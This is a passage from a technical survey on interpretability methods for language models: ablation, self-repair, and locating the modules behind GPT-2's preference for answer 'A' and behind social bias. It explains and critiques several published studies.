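The change in attention 2 counts as self-repair under both erasure and backup, but attention 1 should be described differently in each case. Under erasure, attention 1 adds a net of only 0.8 to the preference, so the ablation effect is a fair summary of its role. With a backup, attention 1 supplies 2.0 of the intact model's preference of 3.7, so the ablation effect understates its role.

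Someone trying to remove the preference also needs to know which mechanism is present. With a backup, zeroing attention 1 leaves the 1.2 that attention 2 then supplies, and removing that requires ablating both. Under erasure, zeroing attention 1 alone removes everything it added. Ablating only attention 2 distinguishes the two mechanisms, because it raises D from 2.5 to 3.7 under erasure and doesn't change D with a backup.

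### Six heads that erase another

A small model provides a clear case of erasure. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of only 512 dimensions. They followed up a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that models may clear old information from the stream to make room for new information. To test this, they measured how much of a head's output o is still present in a later hidden state x:

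x · o / ‖o‖²

The result is 1 if the whole output is still there and 0 if nothing remains along that direction.

For one head in the first layer, the value was about 1 until the third layer, where the attention sublayer reduced it to 0.12. Six of that sublayer's eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output, and more than 112% in a quarter of cases.

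A negative direction alone doesn't show that the six heads were reacting to the first head. To test this, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what these heads read when computing the vectors they copy, and left everything else in place. The value after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the first head.

This makes direct logit attribution misleading. On 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues computed the first head's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, and the part of the six heads' contribution that depended on the first head. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.61, so the six heads canceled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. This is less than the 90.7% above, possibly because the six heads don't cancel every direction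 equally and the logit difference depends on only one direction.

They also wrote four prompts on which the first head seemed important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model favors "bottom" over "top" by 1.07. Attribution showed the head raising "bottom" relative to "top". But when they gave the head input from unrelated text, its contribution stayed about the same. Changing the inputs to the other heads with large contributions on these prompts changed their contributions greatly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions.

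This test suits a study of how a model finds the right answer, because a head that ignores the prompt can't help find it. It doesn't suit a study of token-level preference, because it would rule out a head that pushes toward "A" whatever its input, which is exactly the kind of head such a study is meant to find. The cancellation does weaken the case for the head in GELU-4L, but it is incomplete. By the 61% figure, about two fifths of the push would remain after the six heads, though later layers may erase more.

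Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push helps the right token on some prompts and hurts it on others. When D is always the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", a constant push has the same sign on every prompt, so averaging does not remove it. A better correction is to add the erasing heads' dependent contribution to the first head's own. In the five-term example, this gives 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, the same as the ablation effect.

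### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model chooses between two names in sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. They identified the three name movers mentioned above by replacing each head's contribution to the logits while keeping the other heads' outputs unchanged, which measures something close to a direct effect. They then replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names.

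Ablating the original name movers reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 5%. The researchers then measured direct effects again and found that other heads were compensating for the loss. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these closely resembled the original name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the name of the person giving the object.

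Ablating modules one at a time in the intact model mostly misses such backups. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one, and this ranking scored only 0.60 at identifying the eight backups. The earlier score of 0.94 came from removing the name movers first and then ranking heads by how much their ablation effects grew. If the preference for "A" has backups, ablating modules one at a time could give low scores to both its main source and the backups.

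Nobody has established why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training method that randomly sets parts of the network to zero and so favors models that can work without them. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components sometimes break by accident during training, which would favor robust models in the same way.

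Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one to do it also signals that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers start copying the name when they receive the hidden state that the name movers normally read. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. However, some common types of head don't seem to have such backups.

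### Rescaling and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In many late layers, heads showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the model's prediction. For some heads with large direct contributions, the contribution did not clearly correlate with the effect of ablation.

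Part of this compensation comes from the drop in scale described earlier and needs no response from any later module. If s is the original scale and s′ the scale after the ablation, and no later head or MLP reacts, the logit changes by

(s/s′ − 1) · logit + (s/s′) · change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and s/s′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

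On average, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers. Rushing and Nanda call this figure a rough indication because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as a share of self-repair, not of the direct contribution.

The 30% figure also comes from single logits. The same formula holds for the logit difference, D. If D is 2.5 and a head contributes 0.5 to it, the same change in scale adds only 0.05, and D falls by 0.46. Rescaling then hides about 8% of the head's contribution instead of 58%. Because D is usually much smaller than the logits themselves, rescaling may matter less in a study of preferences than the 30% figure suggests.

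Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron had usually lowered the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. Attention 2 compensates in the same way in the five-term example.

A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP, the neuron that compensated most for one late head offset at least 10% of that head's contribution on more than 40% of the tokens examined. But the neurons involved change with the prompt, and for the head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the compensation and some reducing it, so the strongest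 few can seem to explain more than all of it. Because the neurons vary by prompt, an ablation study of the preference for "A" can't remove self-repair by switching off a fixed list of neurons taken from other text.

### Opposition that exists before ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that these observations have a common cause, which is that later units already oppose the signal in the intact model. They argue that ablation reveals this opposition by removing the signal, rather than causing the units to start compensating.

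The researchers used true-or-false questions, each paired with one that has the opposite answer. They measured the margin between the right and wrong answers' logits, which is much like D. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the model's total effect on this margin.

An ordinary ablation compares the core's original output with a single replacement. Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's activation continuously between its values on the two partner prompts. They call its position on this scale the dose, λ. It is +1 for the original value, −1 for the partner's value and 0 for the midpoint. At each dose, they measured how much a later unit r supported the right answer by replacing its activation with the one on the partner prompt. The result was close to a straight line:

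E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the unit's support for the right answer when the core is at the midpoint, and γ_r measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A negative γ_r means the unit's support rises as the core's signal falls.

One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has a fitted own_r of −1.79 and a γ_r of −1.16. It therefore lowers the margin by 2.95 in the intact model, by 1.79 when the core is at the midpoint and by 0.63 when the core has the partner's value. A researcher who ablated the core by moving it to the midpoint would measure a gain of 1.16 from this neuron and might interpret it as repair, although the neuron lowers the right answer's margin in all three cases.

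Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, negative for 52 and positive for 16. The researchers fitted each line at three doses and checked it at two doses in between, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's response range. This is evidence against a backup that switches on suddenly, though a gentle curve could fit about as well.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. The ten heads included seven backup heads, five of which followed the line. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier research had identified as lowering the correct name's score. The next steepest was −0.13.

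A negative slope doesn't mean that a unit opposes the right answer in the intact model. One attention unit in Mistral has a fitted own_r of +0.30 and a γ_r of −0.08. It supports the right answer by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 at the midpoint, yet the paper classes it as a "counterweight" because of its slope. The data support the claim that the response is already built into the model, but only for some units do they support the claim that the unit opposes the right answer in the intact model.

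*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence that backup and suppression can work differently within one model. As the researchers removed ten heads of Pythia-410M one at a time, a group of suppressing heads gradually stopped suppressing, while the backup heads contributed more. The researchers then left the ten heads running and removed those heads' outputs only from the inputs to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The backup heads may therefore respond to changes that reach them through other modules.

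#### The disagreement over normalization

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, which seems to conflict with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. Their strongest argument is that some units changed from opposing the right answer to supporting it. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't reverse its sign.

The two figures measure different things, though. The 30% is the share of an ablated head's contribution that rescaling offsets by enlarging everything else in the stream. The 4.5% is the most that rescaling contributes to the change in a single later unit, based on three example units in three of the four models.

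The interventions also differ in how they affect the stream's scale. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite answer doesn't necessarily do so, and large doses can enlarge it. Ahmad and colleagues make this point in an appendix, where they say that their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding and recommend controlling for scale in any study that deletes outputs. For a zero ablation of the modules behind a preference for "A", the 30% figure is the more relevant warning, subject to the caveat about single logits.

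#### What the dose leaves out

The evidence covers true-or-false questions at a single answer position and one task in GPT-2. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues examined only units whose write vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units.

Varying the dose also leaves a constant preference for one answer in place. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on a false one. The dose moves it between 5 and 3, around a midpoint of 4. If the neuron pushes the output toward "True" on every prompt, that push is part of the midpoint, and no dose from +1 to −1 removes it. Setting the activation to zero would remove it, but would also move the activation far outside the range where the straight line fit well. The experiments therefore don't show whether later modules counteract a constant push toward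 one answer in the same way that they counteract a signal about which answer is right.

### What each pattern means for a module

The combinations below assume that the researcher used the same prompts, position and replacement for both measures.

| Direct contribution to D | Ablation effect | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large and positive | About the same | The module writes toward "A", and later changes add little on balance |
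| Large and positive | Much smaller | The module writes toward "A", and later changes offset much of its removal |
| Near zero | Large and positive | The module acts through later modules, or removing it damages the model |
| Positive | Negative | Later changes outweigh the module's own push |
| Near zero | Near zero | The module has little effect while the others are intact |

Large values from both projection and ablation are the best evidence that a module pushes toward "A", but they don't show that the preference begins in that module. A late head may only be copying a preference that an earlier module computed. To check this, a researcher can ablate earlier modules and see whether the late head's direct contribution falls.

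If the ablation effect is much smaller than the direct contribution, comparing every later module's contribution before and after the ablation can help explain why. A negative contribution that moves toward zero suggests erasure, and one that rises from near zero suggests a backup. If all contributions grow by the same factor, the cause is rescaling, and repeating the ablation with the original scale will confirm it. Several of these effects can occur at once.

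Modules in early layers often have a large ablation effect but no direct contribution, because they mostly supply information to later modules. Studies of toxic text, discussed below, found a similar mismatch between where toxicity is visible and where intervening on it works. To distinguish an indirect route from damage, a researcher can restore the ablated module's original output in the inputs of one later module at a time, while all the others still receive the ablated version. If this restores the preference through a few later modules, damage is less likely to be the cause.

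A component's direct contribution and total effect can have opposite signs even in a simple model. If attention 2 in the five-term example wrote −1.5 times attention 1's output instead of −0.6 times, D would be 0.7 in the intact model and 1.7 with attention 1 zeroed. Attention 1 would have a direct contribution of +2.0 but a total effect of −1.0. Ablating it would therefore strengthen the model's preference for "A", even though it writes toward "A".

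Projection and ablation values near zero don't rule a module out, because an idle backup gives the same values as a module with no connection to the preference. Repeating the sweep after ablating the strongest known source can distinguish the two, as it did for the name movers.

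## Separating token, position and prompt effects: GPT-2's preference for answer A

Projection and ablation can both show that a module raises "A" above "B" without showing why the model prefers "A". The cause may be how common the token is, where the option stands in the list, or a preference for "A" specifically as an option label. Solved examples in the prompt can also push the model toward one letter, or it may be unable to do the task and fall back on a default. In an ordinary multiple-choice prompt, all of these raise the same logit, so a correct measurement can lead to the wrong conclusion about what a module does.

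Moving the right answer from letter to letter doesn't separate these causes, because "A" always labels the first option in the MMLU versions that Li and colleagues used. *PageRecall* (2026), a benchmark of question answering over scientific papers, describes the same problem with "D", which its system chose too often and which was always the last option. Asking each question with the option texts in three different orders and taking a majority vote raised test accuracy from 84% to 92%. But the labels stayed in alphabetical order, so the vote reduced the preference without showing whether it was for the letter or the position.

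### Permuting labels and contents

To separate the effect of the letter from the effect of position, a researcher has to move the labels as well as the answer texts. With two options, this gives four versions of each question. The table continues the earlier example, in which D was +5 or −1 depending on where the right answer was.

| Label of the first option | D, right answer labeled "A" | D, right answer labeled "B" | Average |
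| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A" | +5.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| "B" | +3.8 | −2.2 | +0.8 |

If the effects add, the preference for "A" regardless of its position is the mean of the two averages, 1.4, and the preference for the first option is half their difference, 0.6. The original prompts showed only the sum of these two preferences, +2.

The 1.4 still combines the effect of "A" being a common token with the effect of it being an option label. To separate them, the researcher can relabel the options "P" and "Q" and measure logit(A) − logit(B) with neither letter in the list. If the result is 1.1, most of the 1.4 doesn't depend on "A" being an option.

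The same comparison works for individual modules because their direct contributions add up to D on every prompt. Suppose only one MLP and one attention head contribute, and the figures are averages over the position of the right answer.

| Module | "A" first | "B" first | Labels "P" and "Q" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Attention head | +0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| D | +2.0 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

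The MLP promotes "A" whatever the options are called, while the head responds mainly to which option comes first. This difference is visible in the other columns but not on ordinary prompts, where the two modules seem to do about the same thing. Removing a position preference would require changing the head.

The arithmetic works only if the effects are additive, and they may not be. A list that starts with "B" is unusual, and a model may handle it differently from a normal list. Testing several label sets, such as digits and letters from the middle of the alphabet, makes such differences easier to notice.

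Content-free prompts, which replace the question and the options with random words, are another useful check. No answer is right, so any consistent choice comes from the letters, their order or the rest of the prompt. The same model's results on real questions show whether it can do the task at all. In the first table, the content moves D by 3 in either direction. If it moved D by only 0.1, even a small letter preference would decide nearly every answer.

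The choice between "A" with and without a leading space also affects the result. Suppose their logits in GPT-2 are 5 and 2, and the two versions of "B" both have a logit of 4. The versions with a space give a D of 1.0. Adding the probabilities of both versions gives

ln( (e^5 + e^2) / (e^4 + e^4) ) ≈ 0.36

so the preference is much smaller if both versions count as answers. Projection works on one token at a time, so a study of modules should report the two versions separately.

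Finally, a researcher can locate the modules with one prompt template and test them on another, for example by replacing "Answer:" with "The correct option is". Testing them on new questions in the same template is a weaker check, because a module that responds to the template will still pass.

### Letters and positions in newer models

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) separated letter from position in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by permuting the option labels. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, their results show a stronger preference for label tokens than for positions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) summarizes the finding more cautiously, saying that a preference for certain letter tokens is a main cause and that position effects, which vary with the model and the task, also contribute.

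Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It uses reordered versions of a few questions to estimate how strongly the model favors each letter regardless of content, then divides each letter's probability by that estimate on all other questions. This subtracts a constant from D. For example, if the estimates are 40% for "A" and 20% for "B", D falls by ln 2, or about 0.7, on each of those questions.

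Ok and colleagues examined what such corrections change, using 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option text appeared once under each letter. If a model sticks to one option text, its answers fall evenly on all the letters. Only questions on which the model changes its choice can make the totals uneven, which leads to an exact formula:

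SD of all answers = flip rate × SD of the answers to flipping questions

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes, and the SD is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. If half the questions flip, and the model answers 55% of those with "A" and 15% with each of the other three letters, the overall SD is 0.5 × 0.173, or about 0.087. A model that flips on every question but chooses "A" 40% of the time and each other letter 20% of the time gets the same overall SD.

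These two models could need different explanations. More accurate models tended to have lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95), and models flipped mostly on questions where their two leading options had similar probabilities. The SD among flipping questions instead followed the letter preference that PriDe estimates. Applying PriDe spread the answers to flipping questions more evenly across the letters but hardly changed how many questions flipped. A model can therefore answer "A" too often because it has a strong preference for "A", or because it knows few of the answers and a weak preference is enough.

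Averaging each question's results over only two orders leaves part of the preference in place. Ok and colleagues tested a method that combines each order with its reverse, which pairs "A" with "D" and "B" with "C". This cancels a steady decline in preference from "A" to "D", but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. In the four-option tests, the remaining preference averaged about half the original, measured by its standard deviation. The study also can't separate the effect of the letter from that of position, because "A" labels the first option in every order.

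Letter and position effects can oppose each other. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten language models to write multiple-choice questions. Llama models often put the right answer at "A", while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to use "B". When the researchers asked for options without labels, the right answers shifted toward the first position, so the labels had apparently been suppressing a preference for that position. If labels have the same effect when models answer questions, a standard prompt could show no preference even though two modules pushed in opposite directions.

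### Letters copied from solved examples

Solved examples can create a preference that a model doesn't otherwise have. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 four-option questions made of random words, each with an arbitrarily chosen "right" answer. Five solved examples preceded each question. In most runs, they moved the right answers to the same position in the examples and the test questions.

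A model with no preference would score 25%. Some models scored above 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but still consistently scored above 50%. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, every model's median score fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several came close to 25%, but some stayed around 50%, so distinct letters weren't the only cue.

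Real questions show the same dependence on examples. Li and colleagues found that adding five examples raised the gap between the best and worst letters from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but lowered it from 7.8 to 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. They note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed. An ablation sweep on these prompts might find heads that copy a letter from the examples, and those heads would have nothing to copy in a prompt without examples. A study of the model's own preference should therefore balance the letters in the examples or leave the examples out.

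### GPT-2 and the first option

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao left them out. Their prompts consist of a question, the words "Answer Choices:", a lettered list and "Answer:". They tested all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Two sets adapted tasks that GPT-2 can do in ordinary sentences: choosing between two names and completing a year. The other three covered the order of three objects, school science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA).

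They selected only questions whose right answer was not "A". The table shows how often each model answered "A", in percent.

| Questions (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names (2) | 45.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Order of objects (3) | 63.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Years (4) | 32.1 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6 | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 |
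| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8 | 81.5 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

Li and Gao conclude that GPT-2 models consistently favor "A", a preference they call anchored bias. That describes Medium and Large well, but Small's preference is much weaker. XL chose "A" for only 17% of the questions about three objects, less than the 33% expected from random guessing.

They also ran a content-free test with 80 prompts made of random characters and 80 made of random words. GPT-2 Large and XL answered "A" on 95–100% of them, and Small and Medium on 65–82%, so the preference doesn't require a meaningful question in the two larger models. But "A" still labeled the first option and "Answer:" still ended the prompt, so the common token, the label and the position all remain possible explanations.

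### Locating the layers, heads and neurons

To find which components favored "A", Li and Gao kept only questions that the model had answered with "A". They projected the output of every MLP and attention head at the last position onto the vocabulary and subtracted the logit of the correct letter from the logit of "A". The MLPs that favored "A" most were all in the last quarter or so of their models: layer 9 of Small, layer 20 of Medium, layer 34 of Large, and layers 37, 38 and 44 of XL, counting from 0. But the MLPs of the last one or two layers favored the correct letter.

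They also identified two attention heads in each model. In GPT-2 Small, these were head 1 of layer 8 and head 8 of layer 10. On an example question about names, both heads attended more to the letter "A" in the list than to the correct letter, "B".

Within the selected MLPs, they first took the ten neurons with the largest product of activation size and value vector length. They then projected each neuron's output and kept the neuron if "A" scored more than 4 above the right letter. The table lists some of the tokens that the remaining neurons' value vectors promote most, with possible interpretations.

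| Model | Tokens promoted | Possible interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | "The", "This", "A", "There", "It" | Start of a sentence |
| Small | "and", "in", "to", "or", "a" | Common short words |
| Medium | "a", "an", "another", "something" | Indefinite article |
| Medium | "first", "First", "1", "Firstly" | First place in a list |
| Large | "A", "An", "Aires", "Ae" | Words starting with "A" |
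| Large | "romeda", "maxwell", "lvl" | None apparent |
| XL | "A", "C", "E", "B", "S" | Capital letters, perhaps as labels |

Li and Gao interpret the lists as evidence that GPT-2's weights store a bias toward "A", which appears when the prompt is a multiple-choice question. They also observe that most of the tokens are stopwords (very common words such as articles and prepositions).

The lists suggest a simpler explanation for several of these neurons. In ordinary text, "Answer:" often precedes a sentence, and many sentences start with "The", "This" or "A". A neuron that predicts the start of a sentence would raise "A" whether or not the prompt contained a list of options. The Medium neuron that promotes "first" is a better candidate for a position preference, and the XL neuron that promotes capital letters is a better candidate for a label preference. Relabeling the options "P" and "Q"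 would test all three ideas. If the sentence-start neurons still raised "A" just as much, Li and Gao would have located neurons that predict the start of a sentence rather than a bias about answer options.

### What separate normalization does to the search

Li and Gao's equations normalize each module's output separately, the error described earlier. Their layer and head rankings therefore show which outputs point most directly toward "A", not which contribute most to it.

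For a single neuron, the consequence is more extreme. Its output is an activation n times a fixed value vector p. LayerNorm divides this by the output's own standard deviation, which is also proportional to the size of n, so the size cancels:

normalized(n p) = ± normalized(p)

apart from LayerNorm's added constant, with the sign of n deciding between plus and minus. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 gets the same score as one with the same value vector and an activation of 10. The threshold of 4 therefore tests only the direction of the value vector. The first step of the search does take size into account, but it uses the length of the whole output, most of which may have nothing to do with "A".

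Every score also includes LayerNorm's constant, which tends to favor common tokens in GPT-2. The constant probably raises the score for "A", the more common of the two letters, relative to "B", even for a module that contributes nothing to either.

The results for the last layers are ambiguous because the right answer was never "A", so a module that lowers "A" on every question looks just like one that promotes the right answer. Li and Gao say that the last MLPs favor the right answers but can't fully correct the bias. These MLPs might instead lower whichever token is ahead, as many late MLPs did in Chinchilla 7B. Adding questions whose right answer is "A" would help distinguish these explanations, because an MLP that favors the right answer would raise "A" on them, while one that lowers the leading token would lower it.

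### Rewriting one value vector

To remove the preference, Li and Gao changed one value vector at a time. If p is the original vector, and u_A and u_R are the unembedding columns for "A" and the right letter, the new vector is

p′ = p − λ₁ u_A + λ₂ u_R

with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8. One such change to a neuron in Small raised accuracy to 100% on all five sets of questions. The best neuron in Large reached 96.7% or more. Medium was harder to change, and its better neuron reached 99.4% on names but only 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. (These figures come from the questions used for the search, but results on a held-out tenth of the questions were mostly similar.)

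Accuracy started at 0% because Li and Gao had kept only questions that the models got wrong by answering "A". This selection also means that a model that never answered "A" would lose no accuracy on these questions, even though it would fail every question whose right answer is "A".

The equation itself explains most of the success. With activation n and final scale s, the edit directly raises the right letter relative to "A" by

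(n/s) · (u_R − u_A) · (8u_R − u_A)

leaving out the learned factors of the final normalization. If u_A and u_R have squared length q and dot product c, this equals

(n/s) · 9(q − c)

Removing "A" accounts for one ninth of the edit's direct effect, and adding the right letter accounts for the other eight ninths. The original vector p doesn't appear in the formula, so the same edit to any other neuron with a similar activation would give the right letter the same direct push, even if that neuron had never promoted "A".

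Li and Gao's appendix shows how much accuracy depends on the added letter. They lowered λ₂ in steps from 8 to 2 and kept λ₁ at 1, so each version removed the same amount of "A". The table gives percent accuracy on ARC-Challenge for three neurons.

| λ₂ | Small, neuron 1853 | Small, neuron 788 | Large, neuron 1541 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| 6 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 93.1 |
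| 5 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 63.9 | 97.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 15.5 | 37.5 |

Editing neuron 1853 with λ₂ = 2 corrected almost nothing. The results don't include λ₂ = 0, which would test the localization most directly. In GPT-2 Small, the search flagged neuron 1853 on 100% of the questions and neuron 788 on 50%, yet editing neuron 788 worked better at every weight below 7. Neuron 788 promotes common words such as "and" and "in". If it has a larger activation, that would explain its advantage without making it a stronger source of the bias, because the activation multiplies whatever the edit adds.

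The edit also seems to contain the answer to each question. Li and Gao write the added direction as "B/C/D/E" and call it the correct choice. Adding the same letter every time can't produce 100% on ARC-Challenge, where the right answers are spread over "B", "C" and "D". If the edit raised these letters equally, GPT-2 Small would have to choose correctly among them on every question. Li and Gao probably inserted the right letter separately for each question. If so, the accuracy measures how easily an edit to one neuron can make the model output a given letter, not whether the model answers better without its preference for "A".

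#### Swapping attention

Li and Gao made a milder change to the attention heads. For each head, they swapped the contribution from the position of "A" with the contribution from the position of the correct letter, which again requires knowing the answer. Doing this to one head in GPT-2 Medium corrected 92.5% of the questions about names, but at most 28% in any other set. Swaps in the other seven heads corrected few or no questions. Li and Gao conclude that MLPs matter more than heads for this bias.

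The comparison is uneven because the MLP edit adds a new vector with weight 8, while the swap only rearranges a head's existing output. Zeroing each MLP and each head in turn would be fairer.

#### Side effects and missing controls

After the MLP edits, the four models still chose the right name in ordinary sentences 79–91% of the time and completed years correctly 96–99% of the time. Li and Gao acknowledge some harm to general ability but don't consider it serious. Perplexity would be a better test, because these two tasks are too narrow to show how the edits affected ordinary text, where an added push toward a letter could matter most.

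The paper also reports that solved examples improve accuracy without any edit to the model. With one example, accuracy averaged 47% for Small, 44% for Medium, 38% for Large and 23% for XL. These figures may reflect very little knowledge. If the test used the same kinds of questions, with "A" never correct, a model that avoided "A" and guessed among the other letters would score 100%, 50%, 33%, 33% and 25% on the five sets, or 48% on average.

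*Anchored Answers* doesn't ablate the modules it locates or edit randomly chosen neurons. Its "full circuit" of the bias is a diagram of every module whose projected difference exceeds 4, and the paper doesn't test whether these modules affect one another. The results support the claim that some late neurons write toward "A" when GPT-2 answers "A", but they don't show that these neurons cause the preference.

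Tang and colleagues ran the kind of control missing here. They found a direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B that separates questions with the right answer at "A" from those with it at "B". Adding this direction while the model wrote a question moved 22.2% of the right answers from "A" to "B". Random directions of the same length moved 8–10%, so without this control, the whole 22.2% would have seemed specific to the chosen direction. Some of the changes also replaced the question itself, for example turning one about the largest desert into one about the largest continent.

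For GPT-2, the corresponding control would apply the same edit to neurons in the same layer that have similar activations but don't tend to promote "A". If accuracy rose just as much, the edit would not be evidence of where the bias comes from. Setting the original neurons to zero, without adding any letter, would then test whether they produce the bias.

### How larger models choose a letter

Models that can do multiple-choice questions seem to rely more on attention. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Using direct logit attribution and activation patching (swapping in outputs from another prompt), they found a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer letter. Some of these heads, called correct letter heads, attend to the label of the right option and raise its logit.

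The researchers then asked how such a head recognizes the right label. They found evidence that it relies partly on the label's place in the list, such as "second item", rather than on the letter alone. But this only partly explained the heads' behavior when the labels were random letters. Ordinary prompts would not have revealed this limit, because "B" is always second in them.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* also traced the choice of letter mainly to attention sublayers in a few middle layers. Later layers raised the chosen letter's score, largely through a few heads. Models differed in how they adjusted to unusual labels, which is another reason to test a localization with more than one label set.

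Similar heads exist in models that answer questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to option labels and copy them to the output. Accuracy was higher for label sets with a larger gap between these heads' highest and second-highest attention weights on the labels. The gap in the same heads also predicted accuracy on a second dataset. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some labels are easier for these heads to tell apart.

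The difference between Chinchilla and GPT-2 may depend less on size than on whether the model does the task. Chinchilla's heads copy the label of the option the model has identified as right. GPT-2 can choose between two names in an ordinary sentence but fails when the same names appear as options "A" and "B". If GPT-2 never connects the letters to the options, its answer may be the most likely word after "Answer:", which late MLPs could supply without using the list of options.

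## Where studies locate social bias, and whether changing those parts removes it

Social bias was among the first behaviors researchers traced to individual parts of a language model. In 2020, Vig and colleagues studied what makes GPT-2 predict "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The nurse said that". They used causal mediation analysis, the framework behind the direct and indirect effects described earlier. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the prompt the same but set the neuron's activation to its value on "The man said that". Most of the effect came from a small part of the network, and some components strengthened the bias while others weakened it.

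Like the earlier swaps between job titles, this intervention can find neurons that respond to the changed word, but not neurons that favor "he" after every title. That partly suits research on stereotypes, because a stereotype is a preference that varies with the job title. Suppose D, which is logit(he) − logit(she), is +3 after "engineer" and −1 after "nurse". The average, +1, is a constant preference for "he", and the 2-point difference from that average after each title is the stereotype. Later studies rarely separate the constant preference from the stereotype. Many don't use a logit difference at all, which makes the locations they report hard to compare.

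### Stereotypes layer by layer

In *Layered Bias*, Prakash and Lee (2023) applied the logit lens to three 32-layer models: OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. One of their datasets, StereoSet, pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, such as "The chess player was Asian" and "The chess player was Hispanic". The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs where the model gives the stereotypical version the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. When they used the lens to compute the score at each layer, it generally rose from the first layer and peaked in the later ones. The score also rose on CrowS-Pairs, a second set of sentence pairs, but less steadily.

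A rise like this is weak evidence about where the bias comes from because, as in the letter-counting study, the two ends of the curve are nearly fixed. The score should be near 50 where the lens returns noise, and it has to end above 50 in a biased model. It also counts only which version of a sentence is ahead, not by how much, so a small lens distortion can change the result for a sentence pair.

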